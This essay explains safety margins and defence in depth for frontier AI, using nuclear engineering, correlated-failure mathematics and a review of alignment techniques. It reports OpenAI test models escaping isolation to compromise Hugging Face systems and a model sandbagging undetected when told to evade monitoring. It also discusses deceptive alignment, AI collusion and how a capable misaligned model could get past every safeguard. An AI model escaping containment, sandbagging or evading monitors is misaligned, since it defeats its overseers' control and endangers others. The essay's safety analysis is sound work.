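# Safety margins and defence in depth for advanced AI, and how to measure the protection they give

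## What safety margins and defence in depth are, and the safeguards AI developers stack

A safety margin is the gap engineers keep between the conditions in which they expect a system to work and the point at which it becomes unsafe. Defence in depth means protecting against a harm with several safeguards, so that the harm happens only if all of them fail. Both ideas are much older than artificial intelligence. Defence in depth began as a military term, and nuclear engineers, chemical plants, airlines and hospitals later adopted it, each with its own vocabulary. Developers of advanced AI now apply defence in depth to their models. OpenAI lists it among its core principles in *How we think about safety and alignment*: "We stack interventions to create safety through redundancy."

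### A bridge and a reactor

Suppose engineers expect the heaviest traffic on a bridge to weigh 1,000 tonnes, and they design the bridge to hold 2,000. The spare capacity is a safety margin that covers errors such as a weak batch of steel, overloaded lorries or a mistake in the load calculation. The engineers don't need to know in advance which error will occur.

The standard example of layered protection is a nuclear reactor. A water-cooled reactor has four physical barriers between the radioactive material and the public: the solid fuel itself, the metal cladding around it, the boundary of the cooling system, and the containment structure. This list comes from *Defence in Depth in Nuclear Safety* (1996), a report that an advisory group wrote for the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and that engineers usually cite as INSAG-10. The group argued that barriers alone do not give enough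 assurance because the barriers also need protection, so it described five levels of equipment and procedure, each of which comes into play when the level before it fails.

| Level | Objective | Main means |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Prevent abnormal operation and failures | Conservative design; high quality in construction and operation |
| 2 | Control abnormal operation and detect failures | Control, limiting and protection systems; surveillance |
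| 3 | Control the accidents that the designers planned for | Engineered safety features; accident procedures |
| 4 | Control severe conditions, keep the accident from progressing and soften its consequences | Complementary measures; accident management |
| 5 | Reduce the radiological harm of a large release | Emergency response outside the site |

The IAEA still bases its method for assessing plants on these levels, as in *Assessment of Defence in Depth for Nuclear Power Plants* (2024).

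Margins belong to Level 1 of this scheme, where generous design makes operators less likely to need Levels 2 and 3. They also stand in for layers that engineers cannot build. No independent level of defence can cope with the sudden failure of a reactor's pressure vessel, so designers choose the materials with care, inspect the vessel regularly and add extra margin. INSAG-10 has two further rules that matter for the comparison with AI. First, the levels should be independent, so that one failure does not spread to the next level. Weaknesses that layers share are the main threat to this independence. Second, having several defences does not justify running the plant with one of them missing.

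In *Human error*, the psychologist James Reason (2000) pictured each safeguard as a slice of Swiss cheese whose holes keep opening, closing and moving. A hole in one slice does not normally matter, and an accident usually happens only when the holes in many slices momentarily line up. This picture fits accidents better than attacks, because someone trying to get past a safeguard looks for the holes. *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents* points out that the picture directs attention to randomness and away from deliberate action.

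### The layers around a frontier model

On 18 November 2026 OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk*, which describes how it protects frontier models (the most capable AI models of their day) during research, internal deployment (use by employees) and external deployment (release to customers). A Japanese news report on it, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), lists the four kinds of protection that OpenAI combines: alignment of the model, security and isolation, safeguards that block dangerous requests or actions, and monitoring backed by a response. The model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before moving to each new stage. OpenAI also ties the required strength of the safeguards to capability thresholds, and in *Path to Astra* it announced that its Astra model was the first to reach the top threshold for cybersecurity.

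A demand is an occasion when a layer has to stop something, such as when a stranger wants a model's help breaking into a company's network.

The earliest safeguard is to filter material on dangerous subjects out of the training data, so that the model never learns it. When this works, the model lacks the dangerous ability itself. But the same knowledge is often both harmful and useful. A model that can find a software flaw in order to repair it can usually find one for an attacker. In *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025), OpenAI observed that attackers and defenders of computer systems often rely on the same techniques, and it declined to depend on restricting knowledge alone.

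If the model has the knowledge, the next layer is its trained behaviour. Refusal training teaches it to decline a harmful request or give a safe answer instead, which should stop the stranger's request. Alignment training has the wider aim of making the model act as its developers intend, for example by respecting the limits of a task. This should prevent damage that no user requested.

Access control limits who can use which of a model's abilities. OpenAI reserves some of its strongest capabilities for people it has vetted, through a programme for cyber defenders called Daybreak and one for life scientists called Rosalind. This is meant to keep the most dangerous help from strangers while still offering it to people who have a good use for it. Developers also restrict what the model itself can access, including files, tools and networks.

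The next safeguard is the classifier, a model that reads inputs or outputs and blocks or flags the harmful ones. It can catch a request that the main model would have answered. OpenAI runs classifiers against cyberattacks and biological weapons, and 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI's employees get the same configuration as the public. Staff who use the coding agent Codex normally have a further check, Auto-Review, which assesses potentially risky actions and hands them back to the user. When a classifier detects a harmful request, the developer can refuse it or send it to a safer or less capable model, an option mentioned in OpenAI's 2025 account.

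Monitoring can detect misuse that no single message reveals, since a request that looks innocent alone may look different beside others. After release, OpenAI uses AI agents and human reviewers to search for users who are misusing its models, and the reviewers can combine evidence from several accounts. Inside the company, the monitors look especially for a model that moves data out or sends confidential information to an unauthorised destination. The protection that monitoring can give depends first on its coverage, the share of demands that are monitored at all. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026), OpenAI monitors most internal and external uses of its models, including every internal use that involves tools. Improving the monitors would not help with the uses that are left out.

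When monitoring finds misuse, the developer can act against the account. Under OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), people who break or circumvent the rules may lose access. By then they may already have received an answer, so this layer mainly protects against further attempts, though it may also deter some people from trying at all.

The remaining two layers deal with demands that may not involve a stranger. Isolation keeps a model under training or testing away from the outside world. OpenAI uses three nested enclosures: a sandbox that narrows the model's permissions, a virtual machine that separates its work from the underlying computer, and a boundary that cuts the whole cluster off from the internet. In July 2026, during internal cybersecurity tests, OpenAI's models got past the controls that should have isolated them and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models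 and data. In *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, OpenAI explains that the models were running with reduced safeguards so that testers could measure their full abilities. There may be no other way to run such a test, but the nuclear rule about missing defences forbids this situation, and it made containment depend more on isolation. OpenAI concluded that isolation alone could not contain highly capable models. It now has teams of its own models try to break out, and it does not claim that the enclosures are impossible to breach.

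Incident response is the last layer, used when the others have failed. OpenAI's Control Room, a central system for research jobs, can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction to halt. It acts on the systems that run the model, so it works even if a researcher forgot to write a stop function into a particular program. If the Control Room goes down, frontier research models also stop producing output. OpenAI says it investigates any breach of a safeguard, whether or not harm followed, and any employee can propose an incident for public disclosure.

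### Misuse and misalignment

The stranger and the escaping test model are examples of two hazards, misuse and misalignment. *Risk Areas* defines misuse as a user intentionally instructing an AI system to do harm against the developer's intent. Misalignment occurs when a model pursues ends or uses means that its developers did not intend. Its extreme form is what OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* calls loss of control, the inability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. In the July incident, "the AI itself was the attacker," as Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Institute said in a remark quoted by Common Dreams. The incident was misalignment because nobody had told the models to target Hugging Face.

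The distinction between malicious customers and misaligned models matters because most layers rely on some feature of the adversary, and the two have different features. Account enforcement and vetted access rely on the adversary being a person with an identity and something to lose. A model that goes wrong during an approved customer's task has already passed both checks. Isolation, by contrast, can hold back a misaligned model in a laboratory, but it does little about a malicious customer of a released product, because the release is meant to give customers access.

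Refusal training makes the model itself the safeguard. This can work well against a malicious user, because the model has no aim of its own that favours the harm. If the model's own aims are the problem, the safeguard is also the hazard, and the developer needs another layer that does not depend on the model's good behaviour. Classifiers for weapons and cyberattacks have a narrower gap. They check for dangerous subjects, so they may miss a model that sends a confidential file to the wrong place during ordinary office work.

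Developers monitor for both misuse and misalignment, but they look for different signs. For misuse, they look at activity across accounts. For misalignment, a useful source is the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before answering. A model that writes down its intention to cheat is easier to monitor than one that does not, so OpenAI measures this property, which it calls monitorability, during training and before release. OpenAI also tests for the two hazards separately. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a chapter on robustness, which covers jailbreaks (inputs that get a model to do what its safeguards should prevent), and another on alignment, which covers obeying restrictions and not deceiving users. A model that does well on one set of tests may not do well on the other.

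This explains why OpenAI emphasises different safeguards at each stage. During research, few outsiders can reach the model, but its alignment is uncertain, and OpenAI holds that it cannot yet rely on alignment alone to prevent harm. The main safeguards at this stage are therefore isolation and monitoring. Employees then use the model with access to the internet, the company's internal messages and its source code. OpenAI calls this a large change in risk because the model is no longer isolated, and relies instead on alignment, classifiers and monitoring. Public release exposes the model to malicious users, and investigation after the fact becomes a main protection alongside alignment and classifiers.

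### Preventing, detecting and limiting harm

Layers also differ in when they act. INSAG-10 uses the example of fire, where a plant needs measures to prevent and detect fires, as well as fire zones and physical separation to limit what a fire can destroy. In AI, data filtering, refusal training and access control are meant to prevent harm, while monitoring detects it. Halting a job or closing an account limits the damage, and so does running a model in an isolated environment if it starts to misbehave there. Some layers can do more than one of these jobs. For example, a classifier can prevent harm by blocking a request, or be set only to detect it by flagging the request.

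The nuclear advisers put prevention first, reasoning that measures that keep a plant in its normal state are generally more effective and predictable than measures that bring an abnormal one under control. Detection protects people only when someone acts on it. *The application of Defence in Depth in nuclear security* makes this point about guarding nuclear sites, where barriers detect or delay an intruder but give little protection without a response.

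In September 2026, a configuration error gave an OpenAI research model limited internet access. Monitors detected this within 15 minutes, 日本時事新聞 reports, and a person began investigating three minutes later, but stopping the job took another two and a half hours. The 35-second stop covers only the time from the instruction to the halt, and most of the delay in September came before that instruction. After the incident, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October and added blocks at two independent layers. Its monitors now pause such work automatically.

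Whether two and a half hours is too long depends on how fast the harm develops. Severe reactor accidents usually unfold slowly enough for staff to diagnose the fault and restore what has failed, and Levels 2 to 4 make use of that time. Some AI harms, such as an intrusion that needs many steps, may also leave time to respond. But once a model has given someone dangerous instructions, closing the account does not take them back, so nearly all the protection against that kind of harm has to come from prevention.

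A list of safeguards is weak evidence of how safe a model is. Eight safeguards might all obstruct a given harm, or only one of them might. Even in the nuclear industry, with decades of operating records, INSAG-10 listed software reliability and the effects of common causes among the things that are difficult to assess by probabilistic methods, and the safeguards around an AI model are mostly software. Developers have begun to discuss safety cases, which are structured arguments from evidence that a system is safe enough, though in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* OpenAI still describes them as an aspiration. Any such argument has to explain how much protection each layer adds and how anyone would know.

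## How the protection of several layers combines

If safeguards fail independently, their miss probabilities multiply. A layer's miss probability is the chance that it fails to stop a demand it meets. Take three layers that each miss 1%. The first lets through one demand in a hundred, the second lets through a hundredth of those, and the third a hundredth of what is left, so one demand in a million gets past all three:

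0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000001

The main attraction of defence in depth is that it can build an excellent system out of mediocre parts. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) compares a single safety technique that fails with probability 0.01 with ten techniques that each fail with probability 0.1. If the ten are independent, the chance that they all fail is one in ten billion. If they always fail in the same circumstances, that chance stays at 0.1 and nine of them add no protection.

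The result therefore depends almost entirely on independence, which means that one layer's failure doesn't change the probability that another will fail on the same demand. Multiplication also assumes that every layer covers every demand. Suppose each of the three layers above covers only 90% of demands. Each layer then lets through the 10% it doesn't cover plus 1% of the rest, or 10.9% in total. If the gaps in coverage are unrelated, about one demand in 770 gets past all three layers. If all three have the same gap, perhaps because one product runs outside all of them, at least 10% of demands get through, however well the layers work on the rest.

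### Failures with a shared cause

A common-cause failure is one event or flaw that disables several layers together. Three classifiers that run on the same servers, for instance, all stop when the servers do. Engineers usually trace the simplest way of putting a number on this to Fleming (1974), in *Reliability model for common mode failures in redundant safety systems*. In the beta-factor model, a fraction β of each layer's failures strikes all the layers at once, and the remaining failures are independent. If each layer has miss probability p, the chance that all n layers miss is approximately

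βp + ((1 − β)p)ⁿ

With p at 1% and β at a tenth, the results are as follows.

| Number of layers | All failures independent | A tenth of failures shared |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| 2 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 925 |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 999 |
| 4 | 1 in 100,000,000 | 1 in 1,000 |

Adding layers cannot reduce the combined miss probability below the shared term βp. The second layer still cuts it by a factor of about nine, but the third cuts it by only 7% and the fourth has almost no effect. A developer who multiplied the miss probabilities of the three layers would underestimate the combined probability by a factor of a thousand, even though nine-tenths of each layer's failures are independent.

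A β of 0.1 is near the optimistic end of the range reported for hardware. *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures* (Littlewood, 1996) cites earlier work that found values between 0.07 and 0.4, which would put the floor in this example between one in 1,400 and one in 250. The paper also repeats a calculation for a system of three components that works as long as two of them do. If the whole system may fail no more than once in a thousand times, each component could fail 1.8% of the time if failures were independent, but must fail less than 0.5% of the time with realistic common causes.

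Littlewood also questions whether β stays constant as components improve. Perhaps the methods that make each component more reliable also remove the shared faults. But shared faults may be different in kind, so that improving the individual components leaves them in place and β rises. He found little hard evidence either way. The same doubt applies to AI safeguards. A developer who retrains three classifiers on every known attack will lower each one's miss probability, but an attack that nobody at the company has thought of is missing from all three training sets. A β measured on last year's classifiers may therefore be too low for this year's better ones.

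### Demands that are hard for every layer

The beta factor summarises how often layers fail together but doesn't explain why. Layers can fail together even when they share no component, because some demands are harder to stop than others. *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) worked this out for programs. At the time, designers of critical systems such as flight controls hoped to gain reliability by having separate teams write versions of the same program and letting the versions vote on the output. Eckhardt and Lee proved that keeping the teams apart isn't enough to make the versions fail independently, unless every input is equally hard.

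The proof carries over to safeguards with little change. Let t(x) be the probability that a layer built in a given way misses demand x. Suppose a developer builds two such layers separately, so that on any particular demand their failures are independent. Both miss demand x with probability t(x)². Averaging over all demands gives

P(both miss) = E[t²] = (E[t])² + Var(t)

where E means the average over demands and Var(t) is the variance of t, a measure of how much the difficulty varies from one demand to another. The first term on the right is what the multiplication rule predicts. The second is the error in that prediction. A variance is never negative, so for layers built alike the rule is always too optimistic, except when t is the same for every demand.

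For example, let 95% of demands be easy, with a miss probability of 0.001, and let 5% be hard, with a miss probability of 0.2. The average miss probability is

0.95 × 0.001 + 0.05 × 0.2 ≈ 0.011

Independence would predict that two layers both miss with probability 0.011², or 0.00012. The true figure is

0.95 × 0.001² + 0.05 × 0.2² ≈ 0.0020

which is about seventeen times higher. The reason is that the first layer changes the mix of demands that the second one meets. Only 5% of the original demands were hard, but 91% of those that slip past the first layer are. The second layer misses 18% of what reaches it. A developer who tests the second layer alone on ordinary traffic will record a miss rate of 1.1%, and that figure is accurate, but it is the wrong one to put into a calculation about the stack.

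Littlewood gives a physical example of the same reasoning, using two emergency cooling pumps. If one pump has failed to start, the conditions are probably bad for pumps of that type, so an observer should expect the other to fail too.

Eckhardt and Lee chose a much milder example to show how large the effect can be. In their hypothetical population of programs, all versions are correct on about 99% of inputs, and no input causes more than a tenth of the versions to fail. The average failure probability is 2 in 10,000. To get below one failure in a billion by majority vote, a designer would need seventeen versions, whereas five would be enough if the versions failed independently. Eckhardt and Lee had no empirical data on how difficulty varies, so the example only illustrates the mathematics. Still, it shows that layers with very low miss rates are not necessarily close to independent, because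 the departure from independence depends on how much the failure probability varies across inputs, and that variance can be large compared with the square of a tiny average.

Developers can rarely calculate this variance in advance. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, point out that estimating t(x) for even one demand would require running many separately developed programs on it, and a real project builds only two or three. They also note that the model assumes the two programs fail independently on each particular demand, which even advocates of diverse software might regard as an unattainable ideal. John Knight and Nancy Leveson's 1986 experiment had already found that separately written programs failed together far more often than they would by chance. Two AI classifiers adapted from the same underlying model, or trained on the same examples,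 could easily share mistakes beyond what the difficulty of a demand explains. The chance that both miss would then be higher than E[t²].

### When an adversary chooses the demand

These averages describe a fixed mix of demands, but an adversary has no reason to send the ones that are easy for the safeguards to stop. In the example above, an adversary who sends only hard demands gets past one layer with probability 0.2 and past two with probability 0.04.

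| Number of layers | Predicted by multiplying averages | Ordinary mix of demands | Hard demands only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.011 | 0.011 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.00012 | 0.0020 | 0.04 |
| 3 | 0.0000013 | 0.00040 | 0.008 |

By the multiplication rule, four layers are enough to bring the chance of failure below one in a million. It takes seven for the ordinary mix of demands and nine against an adversary, and those numbers hold only if all the layers fail independently on each demand.

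*Redundancy and Diversity in Security* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2004) argues that probability is the proper way to express a system owner's uncertainty about who will attack, what they know and when they will succeed. Some security specialists doubt this because attackers act on purpose. The paper accepts that intent changes the pattern of events, since intruders who discover a hole may exploit it intensively until someone closes it. An AI developer could face the same problem when a universal jailbreak, one that works across many harmful requests, starts to circulate. A miss rate measured on last month's traffic may then be badly out of date, because far more of the demands are now hard for the same layers to catch.

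An adversary who knows the safeguards well can choose the demand for which the product of all the layers' miss probabilities is highest. Protection against such an adversary therefore depends on that one demand, not on the average over all demands.

### Layers that are weak in different places

The pessimism of Eckhardt and Lee's result comes from building the layers alike, so that the same demands are hard for both. Littlewood and Miller (1989) extended the model to versions that designers deliberately build by different methods. Each layer now has a difficulty function of its own, and

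P(both miss) = E[t_A] × E[t_B] + Cov(t_A, t_B)

The last term, the covariance, is positive if demands that are hard for layer A also tend to be hard for layer B. If they tend to be easy for B, the covariance is negative and the pair does better than two independent layers would. Other things being equal, two layers built alike are the worst case, because their two functions are the same.

If the second layer in the example still misses 5% of demands with probability 0.2 and the rest with probability 0.001, but its hard demands are a different 5% from the first layer's, the probability that both layers miss a demand falls to 0.00002. This is about a sixth of what independence predicts and roughly a hundredth of the figure for two similar layers. An adversary's chance of success falls by an even larger factor, from 0.04 to 0.0002, because every demand it can send is easy for at least one layer.

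A second layer that misses more on average can still give better protection if its failures correlate less with those of the first. Suppose the second layer misses 5% of all demands, hard or easy. Its average miss rate is almost five times that of the first layer, but the two together miss 0.00055 of ordinary demands, compared with 0.0020 for two layers like the first. Dung and Mai likewise argue, though without numbers, that alignment research should often favour a technique whose failures correlate less with those of other techniques over one that fails less often.

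A developer can remove some shared causes of failure by keeping teams, data and power supplies apart, but at best this makes the layers independent. Requiring the teams to use different methods at least makes a negative covariance possible. Littlewood and Strigini describe a further step, tailored diversity, in which designers who know where one layer is weak make the next one strongest against whatever is most likely to get past it. Monitoring across accounts is a plausible AI example, because a harmful project split into innocent-looking requests is hard for both refusal training and classifiers to catch.

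There is little evidence that anyone has, in practice, built layers that fail together less often than independent layers would. Littlewood and Strigini mention one case, experimental work on different procedures for finding faults in software. An adversary could also undo the gain. In the example before last, if one demand in a thousand is hard for both layers, the average probability of a double miss rises only from 0.00002 to 0.00006, still well below the figure for independent layers. But an adversary who finds one of those demands is back to a 0.04 chance of success, two hundred times higher than before. A test on ordinary traffic could easily overlook such a small overlap.

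### Which alignment techniques fail together

Dung and Mai looked for such overlaps among techniques for aligning AI models. They checked seven techniques against seven failure modes, meaning conditions under which a technique has a non-negligible chance of failing to provide safety.

Three of the techniques fit easily into the way companies already train models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's outputs and training pushes the model towards what they prefer. Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) replaces many of the human ratings with ratings from an AI evaluator that follows written principles. In weak-to-strong training, a less capable supervisor trains a more capable model, in the hope that the model will learn what the supervisor meant and not copy its mistakes.

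The other four differ more from that routine. In debate, two models argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge. Representation engineering finds patterns in a model's internal activity that correspond to concepts such as honesty, then strengthens or suppresses them. In iterated amplification, a human breaks hard tasks into easier ones for weaker AI systems, and their combined results train a stronger system. Scientist AI is a proposed system that explains and predicts but pursues no goals of its own.

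Among the failure modes, a safety tax is what developers give up to make a system safe, often some performance. A technique with a high tax fails if developers decline to accept it. In early deception, a model that is still in training learns to pretend to be aligned. In emergent misalignment, training on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes a model misbehave in many unrelated areas. "Hard evaluation" in the table means that judging an answer is not much easier than producing it, and "bad generalisation" means that a model behaves well only in situations like those in its training.

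| Technique | Safety tax | Extreme or sudden capability gains | Early deception | Collusion between AIs | Emergent misalignment | Hard evaluation | Bad generalisation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RLHF | no | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | yes |
| RLAIF | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Weak-to-strong | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Debate | unclear | yes | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
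| Representation engineering | no | no | yes | no | no | no | yes |
| Scientist AI | yes | table: unclear; text: yes | no | unclear | no | no | no |
| Iterated amplification | yes | no | table: no; text: yes | table: no; text: yes | no | no | yes |

"Yes" means that Dung and Mai consider the technique prone to that failure. RLHF, RLAIF and weak-to-strong training share five failure modes, and the last two also share a sixth, collusion. All three adjust an already trained model with feedback, so they depend on the feedback being accurate and on the model not faking its response. A developer who applies all three is therefore repeating the same kind of protection. In Eckhardt and Lee's terms, each shared failure mode is a region where t(x) is high for every layer.

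Dung and Mai single out debate and representation engineering as complementary. Debate might expose a deceptive model, because there are proofs that an honest debater can win under idealised assumptions. Representation engineering doesn't need a judge who can evaluate the answer, and it doesn't give two models an opportunity to collude. Both techniques are prone to bad generalisation, however. In their discussion, Dung and Mai describe representation engineering as prone only to deception, which contradicts their own table and makes the pair seem to cover more failure modes than it does. According to the same table, representation engineering and Scientist AI have no failure mode in common, though Dung and Mai do not recommend that pair. It is unclear whether anyone could combine the two, since Scientist AI calls for a new design and new training methods, though its proposers also suggest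 using it as a guardrail around an ordinary model.

The disagreements between table and text affect one of the recommendations. Dung and Mai call Scientist AI and iterated amplification promising on paper because they have the fewest failure modes. For iterated amplification, this is true only in the table. In the text they write that AI systems working on different parts of a task may deceive or collude, which brings its total to four failure modes, twice as many as representation engineering has. The text is probably more reliable, because they later name debate and Scientist AI as the only techniques that early deception does not threaten. For Scientist AI, the table has "unclear" for capability gains, but in the text they argue for a "yes", because a sufficiently capable system might develop goals anyway, or do serious harm without them.

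The safety tax also differs from the other six failure modes. If a model deceives its trainers, a second technique may catch it. But each added technique increases the total tax, and a technique that a company rejects because of its tax gives no protection.

Every entry in the table is a judgement by two researchers, who call their analysis "highly exploratory and uncertain". They ran no experiment, and a "yes" could mean a 2% or a 90% chance of failure, so nobody can calculate a covariance from the table. They also left out monitoring, safety evaluations and governance, which they consider promising additions because these work so differently from the techniques in the table. The table therefore gives little evidence about the full set of protections around a deployed model, which includes filters and isolation. Foom, a science journalism site, reported that the companies' techniques do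 not satisfy the principle of defence in depth, which is a stronger claim than the paper makes. It is easier to support Dung's own complaint to Foom that there had been little systematic thinking about what the principle requires of AI companies that invoke it.

### When another layer is a poor use of the budget

Dung and Mai argue that preventing a catastrophe requires an extremely high level of safety, which no single technique can provide. Even a method with a mathematical guarantee depends on people who write code and on machines that break. This is a good argument for having more than one layer, but it leaves open how many to have and how to divide a limited budget among them.

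Oscar Delaney wrote the forum post *When is defense in depth unhelpful?* (OscarD, 2025) after noticing that people only spoke of defence in depth with approval. He accepts several arguments for it. The first money spent on a safeguard tends to buy more protection than the last, so spreading money across several safeguards often makes sense. Different threats may need different defences, and a field with many layers can employ people with different talents. A layer that is unlikely to stop an attack may still delay it or raise the alarm. People are also bad at proving that real systems are safe, which is a reason not to rely on one proof.

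But he also describes several situations in which the money is better spent elsewhere. One is strong correlation between the layers, as when a building's alarms, cameras and locks all run on one power supply. In the beta-factor example, about 0.00108 of demands get through two layers. Adding a third layer of the same kind reduces this fraction by 7%, while halving the share of common failures reduces it by 45%. Once shared failures account for most of what gets through, a developer should look for what the existing layers have in common before building another.

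OscarD also considers an adversary who can get through any number of weak layers with little extra effort. His example is a state attacker who holds unpublished software flaws and faces many consumer-grade firewalls and antivirus programs. He would rather have one highly secure layer. Chris Leong, replying to the post, compared weak layers to six children placed in a row in front of a tank, which he said is not defence in depth. Matching a single layer that misses 10% of such an attacker's attempts would take 22 independent layers that each miss 90%.

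Extra layers can do harm as well. They make the whole defence harder to reason about, and their interactions may give an attacker new openings. A cheap layer may also displace a better investment. OscarD suggests that early in the Covid pandemic, faster testing and approval of vaccines might have been worth more than the many measures that governments combined, but gives no figures.

Another commenter, zeshen, objected that nobody in safety engineering treats layers as a choice between many leaky barriers and one good one. zeshen took the Swiss cheese model to mean that even a barrier you trust needs a second behind it. OscarD replied that limited resources force the choice, however engineers describe it. Both points seem right, but they apply at different stages. An engineer who must meet a fixed standard for each barrier can treat an additional one as a clear gain. AI developers have no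 agreed minimum standard for a classifier or a monitor, so a company can spread the same effort over more and weaker layers and describe the result as defence in depth.

### A capable model as a common cause

Misalignment is the most serious source of correlated failures, because even very different safeguards are all applied to the same model. If that model has aims its developers did not intend, and understands the safeguards well enough to get past them, every layer can fail for the same reason.

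Dung and Mai's table shows two ways this could happen. A model that pretends to be aligned during training could undermine RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong training and representation engineering all at once. Collusion between AI systems would extend the problem to techniques that use one system to check another. OscarD expects the adversary in AI scenarios to often be a superhuman AI or a formidable state, and so considers the weakness of many small defences especially important here.

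Let q be the probability that a model is both misaligned and able to get past every layer, and suppose that such a model would use that ability to cause harm. The probability of harm is then at least q, however well the layers work against other threats. If q is 1%, the probability of harm is at least 1% even if the layers would stop all but one in a million of a human attacker's requests. The one in a million is a failure rate over many requests, while q is the probability that the model has a property that persists across all of them. If the model has that property, the safeguards may fail every time they are needed.

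Layers can still help against a misaligned model, because the ability to get past every layer is a matter of degree. Suppose there are ten layers that fail independently. A model that gets past each one half the time gets past all ten about once in a thousand attempts, while a model that gets past each one 99% of the time succeeds in about nine attempts out of ten. For the first model, an attempt is unlikely to be worth the risk, especially if the developer would shut it down after one detection. Adding more layers of the same strength would hardly help against the second. People who disagree about layering for advanced AI may do so because some have the first model in mind and others the second.

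Layers that do not rely on the model's good behaviour, such as OpenAI's emergency stop, are less exposed to this common cause but not immune to it. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI's models got out of their test environment.

For a superintelligent system, OscarD would prefer one strong argument for its alignment, simple enough to check at every step, to many separate, fuzzier ones. He worries that researchers who find this central problem too hard will build many minor defences instead. But he concedes that strong arguments are hard to find, and that any argument for a very low risk may contain a flaw nobody has noticed. That possibility limits how low the risk can be, which is a reason to keep a second line of defence. Dung and Mai add that the second line need not operate at the same time as the first. A developer could keep an alternative training method in reserve and switch to it if,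 for example, models trained in the usual way began to resist shutdown.

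## How safety margins are defined and sized

A developer who fears an unnoticed flaw in a safety argument can add another layer of defence or stay further from the point where the flaw would matter. Engineers express this margin as a factor of safety, which is the strength of a structure divided by the greatest load they expect it to bear. A bridge designed to hold twice its heaviest expected traffic has a factor of 2. Aviation rules generally require aircraft structures to withstand 1.5 times the largest load expected in service.

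### Why the ratio alone is not enough

The factor of safety compares two single numbers, but real strengths and loads vary, so two structures with the same factor can have very different chances of collapse.

Structural engineers deal with this by dividing the average gap between strength and load by the uncertainty in that gap. The result is the reliability index:

(mean strength − mean load) / √(variance of strength + variance of load)

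A variance is the square of a standard deviation, so if strength and load vary independently, the denominator is the standard deviation of the gap. The structure fails when the gap falls below zero, and the index is the number of standard deviations between the average gap and zero.

Suppose a beam has an average strength of 3 and an average load of 2, a factor of 1.5. If the standard deviations are 0.3 for strength and 0.4 for load, the index is

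(3 − 2) / √(0.3² + 0.4²) = 1 / 0.5 = 2

If both quantities also follow a normal distribution, the load exceeds the strength 2.3% of the time. If both standard deviations are instead 0.1, the factor is still 1.5, but the index rises to about 7 and the chance of failure drops below one in a trillion.

The one-in-a-trillion figure should not be taken literally, because it depends on the far tail of the normal distribution, where engineers have almost no observations. An engineer who knows only the averages and standard deviations can guarantee only that the chance of failure is at most 1 / (1 + index²). That is 20% for the beam with an index of 2 and about 2% for the other. The further reduction from 2% to one in a trillion comes from assuming that the distributions are normal.

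Better knowledge can raise the index as much as extra strength. Halving both standard deviations of the weaker beam raises its index from 2 to 4, and so does increasing its average strength from 3 to 4 with the standard deviations unchanged.

### Margin divided by uncertainty

After the United States stopped explosive nuclear tests in 1992, its weapons laboratories still had to certify that ageing weapons would work. They use a method called quantification of margins and uncertainties. For each step that must succeed for a weapon to function, analysts set the minimum performance required and estimate the performance they expect. The difference is the margin, M. They then estimate U, the total uncertainty in both numbers, and calculate M/U.

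If the ratio is above 1, the step should succeed even if the error is unfavourable and as large as the estimated uncertainty. Analysts want the ratio well above 1 because U is also an estimate and may be too small.

The standard deviations in a reliability index usually come from repeated measurements. U can also include ignorance, such as a possible mistake in a computer simulation, which an expert has to judge. The method can therefore be used where there are no failures to count, but the ratio means little until the analysts explain how they chose U. The beam with an index of 2 has a ratio of exactly 1 if they set U at two standard deviations of the gap, but it has a ratio of 0.67 and fails if they set U at three.

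AI developers are in a similar position, since they cannot release a dangerous model to find out how much harm it does. But a weapon has to perform above a minimum, whereas a model has to stay below a maximum until its developer is ready for it to go higher.

### A worked margin for an AI model

When the calculation is applied to AI, measured capability replaces the load and the capability threshold replaces the strength. The uncertainty consists mainly of ordinary testing error and the elicitation gap, which is the difference between what testers got a model to do and what it can do. Testers may give a model poor tools or too little time, and a customer with better software around the same model may later get more from it.

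In an invented example, a developer tests its models for hacking skill and sets the threshold at a score of 50%. Its current model scores 30%. Testing error could have lowered that score by 5 points, and better elicitation might raise it by 12, so the uncertainty is 17 points. The score has been rising by 3 points a month.

- Margin: 50 − 30 = 20 points
- Ratio of margin to uncertainty: 20 / 17 ≈ 1.2
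- Spare margin: 20 − 17 = 3 points
- Time until the spare margin is gone: 3 / 3 = 1 month

The developer's best estimate is that the model will reach the threshold in nearly seven months, but after one month the developer can no longer be confident that the model is still below it.

Instead of adding the two errors, the reliability index would combine them as √(5² + 12²) = 13, leaving 7 spare points and more than two months. That rule suits errors that are as likely to be too high as too low. Weak elicitation nearly always makes a score too low, so simple addition is safer here.

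The one-month estimate also holds only if the developer tests constantly. If it tests every three months, the score could rise 9 points between tests. The developer then needs a margin of 17 + 9 = 26 points and has only 20, so it should already treat the model as if it had crossed the threshold. The developer also needs time to prepare. If stronger safeguards take four months to build, work has to begin when the margin is 17 + 12 = 29 points, which was three months ago, when the model scored 21%.

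These sums treat a low score as an honest attempt, but a model could underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra could sandbag without detection when testers told it to evade monitoring. This is not evidence that Astra sandbags unprompted, and other evaluations found it less likely than its predecessor to break safety restrictions. The result does mean that U should include an allowance for concealment, but nobody has a good way to quantify one.

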